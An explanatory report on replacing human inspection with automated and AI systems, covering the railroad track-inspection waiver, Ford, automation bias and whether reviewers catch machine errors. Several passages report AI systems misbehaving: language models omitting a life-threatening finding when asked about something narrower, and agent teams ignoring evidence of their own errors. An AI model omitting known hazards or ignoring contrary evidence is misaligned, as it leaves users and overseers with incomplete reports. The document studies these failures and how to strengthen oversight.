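The model does better on short cracks. At 300 mm it does worse than one of the human curves, but Campbell and colleagues tested no cracks longer than about 137 mm, so the 300 mm figure is an extrapolation.

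The comparison probably makes the model look better than it is. The humans and the model examined different sets of cracks. The photographs came from routine inspections, so they show cracks that an inspector had already found. If some cracks are hard for both people and machines to find, the test contains too few of them. The inspectors' marks on the steel might also have helped the model find the cracks.

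The model detected more cracks at higher resolution, and doubling the camera's distance halves the number of pixels per millimeter of crack. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) points out that detection of flaws of the same size can also vary with their orientation, their position and the inspection conditions, and that a traditional curve averages over all of these. An inspector might find 90% of 50 mm cracks overall but only half of those in one awkward corner, which could be where the bridge carries the most load.

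### Drift

Even a good test measures a system's accuracy only at the time of the test. Drift is a later change in products, materials or conditions that makes the system less accurate. On a production line, according to *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), the causes include changes in temperature, humidity and lighting, worn tools and new batches of material. A scale can also go out of calibration, but checking it with a reference weight reveals the error within minutes.

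How much accuracy a learned model loses when the lighting changes depends on its design. Roming and colleagues' system scored 57.4% on a benchmark of eight products under familiar lighting, and 54.4% when the images included lighting it had not seen. The score combines missed defects and false alarms, measured pixel by pixel. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that another detector, scored by a different measure, lost 51.1% of its score on the same benchmark under mixed lighting. A much-quoted drop, from 92.7% to 53.8%, is harder to interpret. *SPARC* (2026) explains that it compares a detector's results on an older benchmark with its results on this one, which also has different products and harder defects.

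A model can also lose accuracy when it is used at a new site. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that medical models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lost accuracy on images from other scanners. A manufacturer that installs the same inspection model in a second factory should therefore test it again there.

*Renormaly* (2026) describes how new lighting or a moved camera can make good items look unfamiliar and cause false alarms. Staff are likely to notice false alarms quickly because rejected items pile up. Missed defects leave the factory with the good items, so the detection delay (the time before anyone notices the failure) can be much longer.

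Random checks on passed items are a slow way to detect a fall in the machine's catch rate. In the million-vial example, about one passed vial in 49,500 is defective. Suppose drift cuts the catch rate from 98% to 80%, so that ten times as many defects get through. If staff carefully re-examined 10,000 passed vials, they would expect to find only two defective ones, and there is a 13% chance that they would find none. They would learn much more by putting 100 known defective vials through the machine, which would now miss about 20 of them instead of two. This test only covers the kinds of defect they think to include.

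Some systems keep learning as conditions change, but *InCLAD* (2026) cautions that they can accumulate errors if nobody monitors production carefully. If a cutting tool wears down over several months, for example, a system that treats each day's output as normal may gradually learn to accept the damage.

### Faults nobody asked about

A model trained on labeled defects looks for only those kinds of defect. Kulkarni and colleagues leave the detection of unknown foreign objects to future research, so their system could presumably pass a car with something unexpected stuck to the door. A system that has learned what normal products look like should do better, since it doesn't need examples of each defect. But Roming and colleagues found that theirs had trouble detecting when something was missing, such as a broken-off piece of a wall plug or the contents of a vial, even though a scale would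 immediately reject an empty vial. This may be because the system judges an image patch by patch, and a patch of empty glass can look much like clear glass elsewhere.

Models that combine vision and language can answer open questions about an image, which might help with unexpected faults. *AD-Copilot* (March 2026) presents one built for industrial inspection. The model matched human experts at naming the type of defect but trailed them at telling defective items from good ones and at locating the fault. General-purpose models have improved considerably since then.

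Language models may leave out a hazard that they are able to report. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 descriptions of chest scans, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung. When asked to report everything significant, four language models mentioned the second finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of them mentioned the second finding.

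In that last case the models were following instructions. The middle result is more worrying for inspection, because a request for a detailed work-up does not forbid mentioning other findings. More capable models did not reliably avoid the problem. In a smaller test of 24 descriptions, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding when asked about the nodule, though only nine of its answers were usable for that comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely mentioned it, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in at least 83% of cases, even when told to leave it out.

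Shin used invented descriptions rather than factory images, and language models judged most of the answers. The effect was weaker in a parallel set of driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious. But a manufacturer could easily make the same mistake by asking a model whether a vial's label is straight and assuming that the glass is intact if the model doesn't mention it.

Shin also tested a remedy by giving a second model the description and the first model's report, and asking it to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. The second model recovered the finding in all 24 cases, but it also raised false alerts in three of 24 cases with no second hazard. At that rate, a production line would generate about 125,000 false alerts for every million good items.

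## What happened where human inspection was cut back?

A test can show how many faults a machine misses, but not what happens when a company relies on it and sends fewer people to look. Two American cases offer some evidence. Freight railroads have won permission to halve routine visual inspections on much of their busiest track, and Ford has said it relied too heavily on AI to produce well-made cars.

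### Measuring track from a moving train

Federal rules dating from 1971 require railroads to inspect most busy main lines by eye twice a week. An inspector walks the track or drives slowly along it, looking for problems ranging from rotten ties and cracked joints to blocked drains. Automated inspection is narrower. It measures the track's geometry, meaning the distance between the rails (the gage), the difference in their height, how sharply that difference changes, and how straight and level each rail is. Sensors on a locomotive or railcar take readings as the train runs, and a computer compares them with federal limits. These systems mostly take direct measurements, as a scale on a filling line does, rather than using cameras and software trained to recognize defects.

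The rules sort track into classes, and higher classes allow faster trains but set tighter limits. On class 4 track, where freight trains may run at 60 mph, the rails may be at most 57.5 inches apart. If a system measures 57.6 inches, the railroad must repair the track or treat it as class 3, where freight trains are limited to 40 mph. At 57.9 inches, the track would qualify only as class 1, and freight trains would have to slow to 10 mph. A defect that lowers the track by two or more classes counts as severe.

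According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021), the machines measure gage to within 0.04 inches, whereas an inspector on foot with good hand tools would probably come within an eighth of an inch. Some railroads also use cameras and machine learning to examine ties and other parts. But the agency's *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023) warned that these newer systems had not proved as reliable as visual inspection, and that no combination of existing technologies could find every defect the rules cover.

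### The trials

Railroads have always been free to run track geometry systems in addition to visual inspections, but they need permission from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to cut visual inspections in return. In 2018 the agency let BNSF try this on about 1,348 miles of track, mainly used by coal trains, in Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming. The FRA's *Approval of BNSF Railway Company Test Program* (2018) set out four phases, in which visual inspections of the main line fell from twice a week to once a week and then to twice a month. A geometry car ran about weekly at first and at least twice a month later. To continue, BNSF had to reduce the rate of geometry defects from a 2014 baseline of 6.95 per 100 miles to 4.6 in the last phase.

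Five other large railroads ran their own trials, which achieved less. None of the six kept to its timetable, and CSX ran its trial for 32 months without cutting visual inspections below twice a week. In November 2021 the FRA told Congress that no derailment related to track geometry had occurred on any of the trial routes. That is reassuring about the machines, but it leaves out derailments from other kinds of fault. Any derailments caused by cutting visual inspections would mostly be of that kind.

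The FRA had asked its Railroad Safety Advisory Committee, which includes railroads and unions, to recommend how to combine the two kinds of inspection. A working group met 11 times, failed to agree, and closed the task in March 2024. In 2022, the FRA had cited the group's unfinished work when it refused to let BNSF extend its program to more routes. BNSF sued. Writing for a federal appeals court, Smith (2023), in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, found that the agency had "barely articulated any basis at all" for the refusal. The FRA refused again, and Smith (2024), in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, ordered it to grant the extension. Another judge, James Graves, agreed that the refusal was unjustified but thought the order disregarded the agency's safety expertise.

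The 2024 opinion also agreed with the FRA that, because railroads can use automated inspection anyway, the relevant comparison is between automation with a full schedule of visual inspections and automation with a reduced one. Much of the evidence that railroads cite does not make this comparison. Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* reports that the rate of geometry defects on BNSF's Chicago–Los Angeles route fell by 63% between 2020 and a three-month period of 2021. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade group, cites reductions of 90% in some cases. A railroad that measures its track more often and repairs what it finds should have fewer geometry defects whether or not it also cuts visual inspections.

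In 2021, the FRA let BNSF continue with fewer visual inspections, partly because inspectors were finding a consistent number of defects by eye, according to Railway Age's *Crawford to Bose*. But that number can stay the same while each defect goes undetected for longer. If inspections are evenly spaced and always catch a defect on the first visit after it appears, the average delay is 1.75 days with two inspections a week, 3.5 days with one, and about 7.6 days with two a month.

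### Where 4.54 and 0.01 come from

*Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press story in The Hill, reports that over two years of testing, manual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, while the technology combined with reduced inspections found 4.54. In the 2023 court opinion, Smith gives the same numbers and attributes them to "observation by BNSF", which was a party to the case. But the opinion gives 4.54 as the rate for the technology alone. It also mentions an FRA finding that the machines identified 200 defects for every one found by eye, less than half the ratio of 454 from BNSF's figures.

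The 4.54 almost certainly counts geometry defects. Figures from the FRA's own measuring cars for 2022 to 2024 (Federal Railroad Administration (2024)) work out to between 4.5 and 5.1 geometry defects per 100 miles, and 4.54 is also just under the 4.6 that BNSF had to reach in its trial. It is less clear what the 0.01 counts. One defect per 10,000 miles of inspection seems far too low if it includes every rotten tie and missing spike. Perhaps it covers only the geometry defects that inspectors noticed. In that case the comparison is fair for geometry but ignores most of what inspectors look for. If the 0.01 does cover everything, the comparison is between geometry defects and defects of all kinds.

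Both figures are rates per mile inspected, which also favors the machine because inspectors cover the same track repeatedly. Someone who inspects 100 miles of track twice a week covers 10,400 miles a year and, at BNSF's rate, finds about one defect. A machine that inspects the same track once a month covers 1,200 miles a year and finds about 54. That is about 52 times as many defects over the year, compared with 454 times as many per mile inspected.

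Even the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, the union that represents track inspectors, agrees that the machines find more geometry defects.

### What the railroads asked for and what they got

In April 2025 the AAR asked the FRA to let its members cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month. They would have had 72 hours to deal with ordinary geometry defects and 48 hours for severe ones. In a decision letter of December 5, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) allowed a cut to once a week. It reasoned that most of the trials had used this frequency and that railroads should demonstrate it widely before going further. The waiver lasts five years, and any railroad can use it if it gives 30 days' notice and meets these conditions:

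| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Automated runs | At least monthly on all main track and sidings on the chosen routes |
| Human review | A qualified person reviews all the data, and every reading over a limit counts as a defect unless that person finds it erroneous |
| Response | The railroad repairs the track or slows trains at once for severe defects, and within 24 hours for others |
| Limits | At most 2.0 defects and 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles tested |
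| Exceeding either limit | Full visual inspection resumes the next week and continues until both rates are back within the limits |
| Reporting | The railroad reports monthly, the FRA publishes the reports with its analysis, and any derailment must be reported within 24 hours |

The limit of 2.0 is less than half the rate that the FRA's own cars have found nationwide, so it should keep the reduced schedule off badly maintained track. It also means that good results under the waiver may not apply to track in worse condition.

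Railroads can propose how to group their routes when calculating defect rates, and a line over the limit can pass if its group's average is under it. Suppose a line has 20 defects in 500 miles tested, or 4.0 per 100 miles, which is twice the limit. If the railroad groups it with 1,500 miles of better track that have 15 defects, the average is 1.75, and the line keeps its reduced inspections. The FRA advises railroads to group routes with similar traffic and operations, which might or might not prevent this.

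A more serious weakness is that the limits count only geometry defects. An increase in rotten ties or cracked joints would not bring back full visual inspection unless the track also moved out of shape. BNSF's 2021 waiver included a measure of the defects that inspectors found by eye. The new waiver requires railroads to report those defects but sets no limit on them.

The person who reviews the data has considerable influence. The 24 hours start only once the reviewer validates a reading, and the FRA requires railroads to act promptly but sets no deadline for validation. Railroads must check confirmed defects on the ground, but the letter does not require ground checks of readings the reviewer dismissed. The FRA can run its own cars over the same track and compare the results.

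The letter also forbids railroads to manipulate the measurements, and it describes how one might try. Before an automated run, the railroad orders all trains on a line to slow down. The track then only has to meet the looser limits of a lower class, so some defects no longer count. After the run, the railroad lifts the order without repairing anything. Railroads may still slow trains as a precaution, as long as they keep the restriction until they have fixed the track.

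### The unions' case and the railroads' reply

Tony Cardwell, the inspectors' union president, called the technology "a glorified tape measure" in the Associated Press story. His union says automated systems can detect only 26% of track defects and only a person can find the rest, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). These percentages are hard to use without knowing which kinds of defects they include, because a missing spike and a badly misaligned rail are not equally likely to derail a train.

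Senators opposed to the waiver wrote in a letter that inspectors learn to look for 17 kinds of problem besides geometry, including broken ties and obstructions on the line (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2025). In 2021 bad track derailed a train near Joplin, Montana, killing three passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that automated inspections should not "supplant an inspector physically examining a track". Larsen and Titus, two House Democrats, cited that conclusion when they urged the government to reject the AAR's request. The Federal Railroad Administration had recently taken a similar view in *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), a proposed rule that would require at least three automated runs a year on many lines. It wrote that the technology was "not a substitute for visual track inspections".

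Mike Rush of the AAR replied that the machines detect the symptoms, because the rails move when ties rot or the stone beneath them shifts, and the system measures that movement. This is plausible for gradual damage but less convincing for a cracked joint, which may hold the rails in place until it breaks, or for a tree across the line. In World Socialist Web Site's *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (2026), a strongly partisan article, a CSX inspector similarly said the systems were good at following slow trends but could not find faults that appear quickly, such as cracks in joints and switches. The waiver leaves in place separate federal rules that require automated tests for flaws inside the rails.

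The railroads also argue that fewer routine inspections give inspectors more time for switches and other equipment that machines check poorly. Norfolk Southern says conditions improved in areas its automated system could not inspect during its 18-month trial, because inspectors spent longer on them. If so, this would be the best argument for the waiver, since it concerns the faults at issue. But it depends on the railroads keeping the inspectors and giving them that work, and the waiver requires neither. Jared Cassity of SMART-TD, another rail union, noted that nothing had prevented railroads from using more automation already and concluded that they wanted to reduce staff, according to Lassen (2025), in *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*.

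Roy Morrison, safety director of the inspectors' union, raised a different concern, that halving the visits might make inspectors less familiar with the track and so lose some of the skill people need to catch a machine's mistakes. He said an inspector who sees the same track twice a week often senses that something is wrong before knowing what it is.

### Since July 2026

CSX planned to start using the waiver on July 1, 2026, on more than 3,000 route miles, including parts of its busy East Coast line. Leffler reports in *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* that the railroad would rely on nine uncrewed boxcars, two traditional geometry cars and one locomotive-mounted system. The CSX inspector complained that dispatchers always send such trains down the same tracks, so two of the tracks in his territory would never be measured. On the routes covered by the waiver, the monthly requirement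 should prevent this, except on crossovers between tracks and at diverging routes.

No analysis of CSX's first months appears to be public yet. On July 3 a CSX train derailed in Richmond, Virginia, and three cars ended up in the James River. The company blamed track that had buckled in the heat (Scott, 2026, *CSX says extreme heat caused July train derailment in Richmond*). It is unclear whether the waiver covered that track. Even if it did, the new schedule was only two days old, and rails can buckle within hours on a hot afternoon, so a second weekly inspection might well have missed it too.

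Norfolk Southern's track through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on August 2. Four trains have derailed just west of the city this year, two of them after that date. The company told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the automated system only as a supplement. If so, reduced inspections did not cause the derailments, and a good safety record there would not show that reducing them is safe. The FRA says in its letter that data from a railroad that keeps its full inspection schedule cannot count as evidence for cutting inspections.

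Where railroads do cut inspections, derailments may be too rare to show quickly whether safety has worsened. Suppose a company would normally expect five track-caused derailments a year on its waiver routes, and the cut raises that to seven. Without the cut, it would still have seven or more in about 24% of years by chance. The railroads also choose the routes themselves, so any difference from the rest of the network could come from how they chose the routes rather than from the cut in inspections. OSHA avoided that problem by picking workplaces at random. The FRA could have railroads nominate pairs of similar routes, then randomly choose which route in each pair gets fewer inspections.

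The agency has some time to improve the evidence, since it plans to wait until after the first year to consider allowing a further reduction. Congress might intervene before then, since an amendment to a House transportation bill would preserve the twice-weekly schedule.

### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford's case involves AI more directly, but what the company cut back is less clear. In June 2026 Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that Ford had "mistakenly" expected that simply introducing AI and giving it the company's design requirements would produce a high-quality product. *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality* (Moore, 2026) adds that many experienced engineers had left before Ford built their knowledge into its AI systems. Over three years the company brought in several hundred veteran engineers to train younger staff,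 improve the data and reprogram the tools.

Accounts differ on how many of these people had left Ford and returned. Moore says that Ford rehired about 300. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, says that the 350 included people from suppliers as well as former Ford employees. According to The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), the 350 were a mix of rehires, new hires and promoted employees, despite the headline. The number who returned is therefore probably well below 350.

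Poon was talking mainly about design, although many headlines presented this as a company replacing people with AI and then regretting it, which may be partly true. Inspection on an assembly line checks whether a car matches its design, so if the design is faulty, every car can pass inspection and still need a recall. Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, said that the veterans now lead mandatory design reviews to find weaknesses before a part reaches the factory, replacing an older approach of finding and fixing problems there. The executives do not say in any of these accounts how many inspectors Ford had replaced or how many defects its automated checks had missed.

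The inspection system that Ford did describe keeps a person involved. It uses ordinary smartphones as cameras to check things like hose and electrical connections. When it finds a problem, it alerts a worker, who can fix the problem before the part moves down the line. Ford has more than 1,000 of these cameras in 33 plants and says they have performed millions of inspections. But if workers stop checking the connections themselves, a loose hose that the system misses will probably not be fixed.

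Ford's results since then have been mixed. In 2026 it rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car owners, with 152 problems per 100 vehicles. But The Next Web reports that by late June Ford had issued 51 recalls that year, more than twice as many as any other manufacturer, and that they covered more than 11 million vehicles. Rogelberg reports that Ford had already set a record in 2025, with 90 recalls by July. Neither outlet cites NHTSA data for these counts, so they are best treated as approximate.

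J.D. Power asks only about the first 90 days of ownership, while many safety defects take longer to appear and recalls often concern older cars. Ford sells roughly two million vehicles a year in the United States, so most of the 11 million must date from earlier years, even allowing for cars recalled more than once. Galhotra expects recalls to decline as newer models replace the old ones, but he would not give a date. If he is right, cars designed after the veterans arrived should be recalled noticeably less often than earlier models were at the same age.

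Even that would not show how much of the improvement came from restoring human judgment, because Ford is expanding its use of AI at the same time. Besides the veterans and their design reviews, it has added more than 100,000 AI-powered software tests and a 40-person team to oversee software quality.

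## Can human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The track waiver and Ford's camera system both depend on a person to act on the machine's reports. In human review, that person checks an automated verdict and can change it before it takes effect. This protects the public only if reviewers notice the errors, and people were missing defects long before any inspection was automated.

### How well people inspect unaided

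In a very simple accept-or-reject task, an inspector may make only about one error in 1,000 items. Most inspection is harder, and See, Drury and colleagues report typical error rates of 20% to 30% in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (2017). That range comes from work Drury published in 1975, but some later results are no better. In some studies of liquid penetrant testing, which uses dye to make surface cracks visible, inspectors found only about half the flaws. People have more trouble finding a defect than judging one they have found.

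For *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories, which helps maintain US nuclear weapons, tested 82 inspectors on 140 precision parts with eight kinds of defect. The inspectors rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80%. They also rejected 35% of the good ones, which is unusual because inspectors generally miss defects more often than they reject good items. Using the inspectors' own confidence ratings to decide which parts needed another look was not an effective way to improve accuracy.

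Hiring better inspectors is difficult too. Another Sandia team collected data from more than 1,000 airport screeners and looked for tests that would identify talented screeners. No test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the differences in accuracy.

### Rare defects

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarizes experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of images did. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

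Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe two changes that could explain why people miss targets more often when they are rare. Searchers give up sooner on each image, and they demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Feedback may contribute, since in studies of road hazards and abnormal blood cells, people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when the researchers told them how they were doing. Repeated confirmation that no target was present seems to teach people not to expect one.

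A good inspection machine makes defects rarer for the people who review its work. In the million-vial example, one vial in 1,000 was defective before inspection, compared with about one in 49,500 of those the machine passed. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each passed vial would encounter a defective one every 69 hours of work, on average. This defect rate is far below the 1% rate in Wolfe's experiments, so reviewers may miss more than 30% of the defects.

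### Following the machine

Reviewers also see the machine's answer, which can mislead them. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow an automated verdict even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they were led to think came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms they put in the right category on the standard scale of suspicion.

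| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group chose the wrong category more often than the right one when the suggestion was wrong, though a wrong category did not always mean a missed cancer.

A newer experiment found the same bias toward false alarms, but not in all readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers gave 19 such ratings both times. Each group had only three readers, so this is weak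 evidence that experience protects against the bias, and the mammography results suggest that it does so only partly.

Training reviewers about AI may not be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, covers a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### Falling attention

A reviewer with automation bias gives the machine's verdict too much weight, while one whose attention has fallen may not examine the item properly. See and Drury's review warns that automation can turn an active inspector into a passive monitor, which makes it harder to stay alert. The review cites a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection.

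*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on people's attention to an AI system's work, in programming rather than factory inspection. Each of 36 participants worked on six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in another two it had an error that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

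The participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they still rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They made at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, but these checks often could not have revealed the defect. For example, one program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this, but rerunning the supplied example might not. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize what it meant.

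A visible failure may have made people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. The 50% rate in the next task is only modestly above the overall rate of 39%, so most of the contrast comes from those six people's poor results. Across all the tasks, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already met a visible failure.

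Inspectors might do worse than the programmers, who had minutes for each task and could run tests. An inspector on a production line may have only seconds to look. The programmers also had far more reason to stay suspicious than someone checking vials, because a third of their tasks contained a silent defect. But some of them said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher, so inspectors might instead do better.

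### Losing the skill

Reviewers who rely on a machine for months may become worse at finding defects without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced an AI detection system. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones.

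Sánchez treats this as a signal rather than proof, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in the patients or the workload. AI can also improve results while it is in use. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, a similar system raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Any loss of skill would matter most when the system breaks down or when a reviewer has to find what it missed. A company can also lose skill when experienced people leave, as happened at Ford.

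### When review is only nominal

A signature on a form doesn't show that anyone exercised judgment, even where the law requires a human reviewer. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which reviewers cannot in practice judge independently. They suggest measuring the time spent on each case, how often reviewers overrule the system, and how many planted errors they catch.

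Whether reviewers have enough time is the easiest thing to check. Suppose software sorts complaints for a drug manufacturer, and one employee must approve 600 of its decisions in six working hours, or one every 36 seconds. If a typical complaint is 400 words long and the employee reads 240 words a minute, reading it takes 100 seconds. Reading all 600 would take nearly 17 hours, so the employee must approve most of the decisions without fully reading the complaints, and may later be blamed for missing an important one.

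The number of overrides is also informative if the company knows roughly how often the software is wrong. If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *w* the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly changes, then

share overruled = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*.

The table assumes a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and makes no wrong changes.

| Software's error rate | Errors in 600 decisions | Expected overrides |
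|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 24 a day |
| 1% | 6 | About 5 a day |
| 0.01% | 0.06 | About one every 21 working days |

At a 5% error rate, a reviewer who changes only two decisions a day is almost certainly missing most of the errors, unless the software has improved since its test. At a 0.01% error rate, even this good reviewer would have a 38% chance of going 20 working days without overriding a decision. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a long run of unchanged approvals may mean either that the system is very good or that the review is ceremonial.

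A reasonable number of overrides can also be misleading. Someone who changed 4% of the decisions at random would make 24 overrides a day, as many as the good reviewer in the first row, but would correct only about one of the 30 errors. The company therefore has to check a sample of the overrides to see whether they were right.

A company can measure a reviewer more directly by planting known errors in the work. If it plants 50 in a month, a good reviewer might catch 40, while someone who approves everything will catch none. As with machines, a reviewer can get a perfect score on a small test and still have a substantial miss rate.

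### Making review work

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, one or two radiologists read every mammogram, depending on the software's risk score. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), which suggests that the lighter workload did not cause more missed cancers.

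The trial tested the radiologists and the AI together, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed or how often they corrected the AI. See and Drury's review cites 1993 research in which combinations of people, sensors and computers typically inspected better than any of them alone.

A common proposal is for reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree with an AI system more readily if it answers first. This is a good reason to try the idea, but the paper does not test it, and reviews would take longer because reviewers would have to inspect every item from scratch.

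Reviewers also need the original evidence, such as the photograph or the full complaint, because a summary may omit the detail that shows the machine is wrong. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A person reading the full record might have noticed this evidence, but the study involved no human reviewers, and some of Dissanayake's participants overlooked evidence they had produced themselves.

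Planted defects can help reviewers as well as test them. Airport X-ray systems in many countries insert fake images of weapons into pictures of real bags, then tell the screener that the image was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this approach on 102 students looking for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and gave feedback on them. This worked when the added displays were spread through the session, and also in a version where they came in one block and only half of them had a T. False alarms remained below 2.2%.

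The benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target the researchers planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the planted displays. A factory that plants only scratched vials may therefore do little to help its reviewers notice underfilled ones.

The number of planted targets was also large. The 50 in the spread-out version raised the share of displays containing a T from 10% to 25%. A factory where one vial in 1,000 is defective would have to plant about 110 defects for every 1,000 real vials to reach even the 10% starting share. It could insert images instead of physical vials, so that no planted defect could be shipped by mistake.

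Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Planted cases might still be useful where a company can't afford a second reviewer.

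Feedback on real work may help people direct their checks. Dissanayake's participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before, but those checks more often led them to the defect. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

### Wrong overrides

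Reviewers can also change a correct verdict into a wrong one. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and bias. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by several radiology societies, describes algorithmic aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's output, as the opposite of automation bias.

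Human review is most dangerous when the machine is more accurate than the reviewer. In the vial example, the machine rejected 980 defective vials and 9,990 good ones, so a perfect reviewer would overrule 91% of its rejections. A reviewer only as accurate as See's inspectors, who missed 15% of defective parts and rejected 35% of good ones, would rescue about 6,500 good vials, saving about $32,000 at $5 each. But that reviewer would also release 147 defective vials, which would cost more than $7 million at $50,000 each. The number of defective vials leaving the factory would rise from 20 to 167.

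If the same reviewer examined the vials that the machine had passed, the review would catch 17 of the 20 defective ones, saving $850,000. It would also reject about 346,000 good vials, costing $1.7 million. A reviewer who caught as many defects but rejected only 2% of good vials would waste about $99,000 worth, so the review would be worthwhile if wages came to less than the remaining $751,000.

These figures apply one group's error rates to a different product and assume that the reviewer finds the machine's mistakes no harder to judge than other vials. Even so, releasing a vial the machine has rejected is so risky at these costs that the manufacturer might require a second test before reviewers can do it, while still letting them reject vials the machine has passed. The track waiver has no equivalent safeguard for readings that a reviewer dismisses.

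People may also fail to benefit from a more accurate system. In a trial of diagnosis from written cases that Sánchez describes, physicians scored 74% on their own and 76% with GPT-4, an AI model that newer ones have since overtaken. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have scored 16 points higher if they had adopted the answers it gave when working alone. The trial does not directly measure how often people wrongly override a system, because the physicians were consulting GPT-4 rather than reviewing its verdicts.

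## Why does an error do more harm as human review shrinks?

Even an imperfect reviewer catches some of the defects that a machine has passed. If a company cuts that review, the machine makes no more mistakes than before, but more of them reach customers. The expected harm is

*N* × *d* × *m* × (1 − *c*) × *h*,

where *N* is the number of units, *d* the share that are defective, *m* the share of defective units that the machine passes, *c* the share of those misses that review catches, and *h* the average harm from a defective unit that escapes.

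In the million-vial example, the machine missed 20 defective vials. If human reviewers checked every vial the machine passed and caught 60% of its misses, 8 defective vials would reach patients. If they checked only a random half of the passed vials, 14 would reach patients. With no review, all 20 would, which is 2.5 times as many as with full review.

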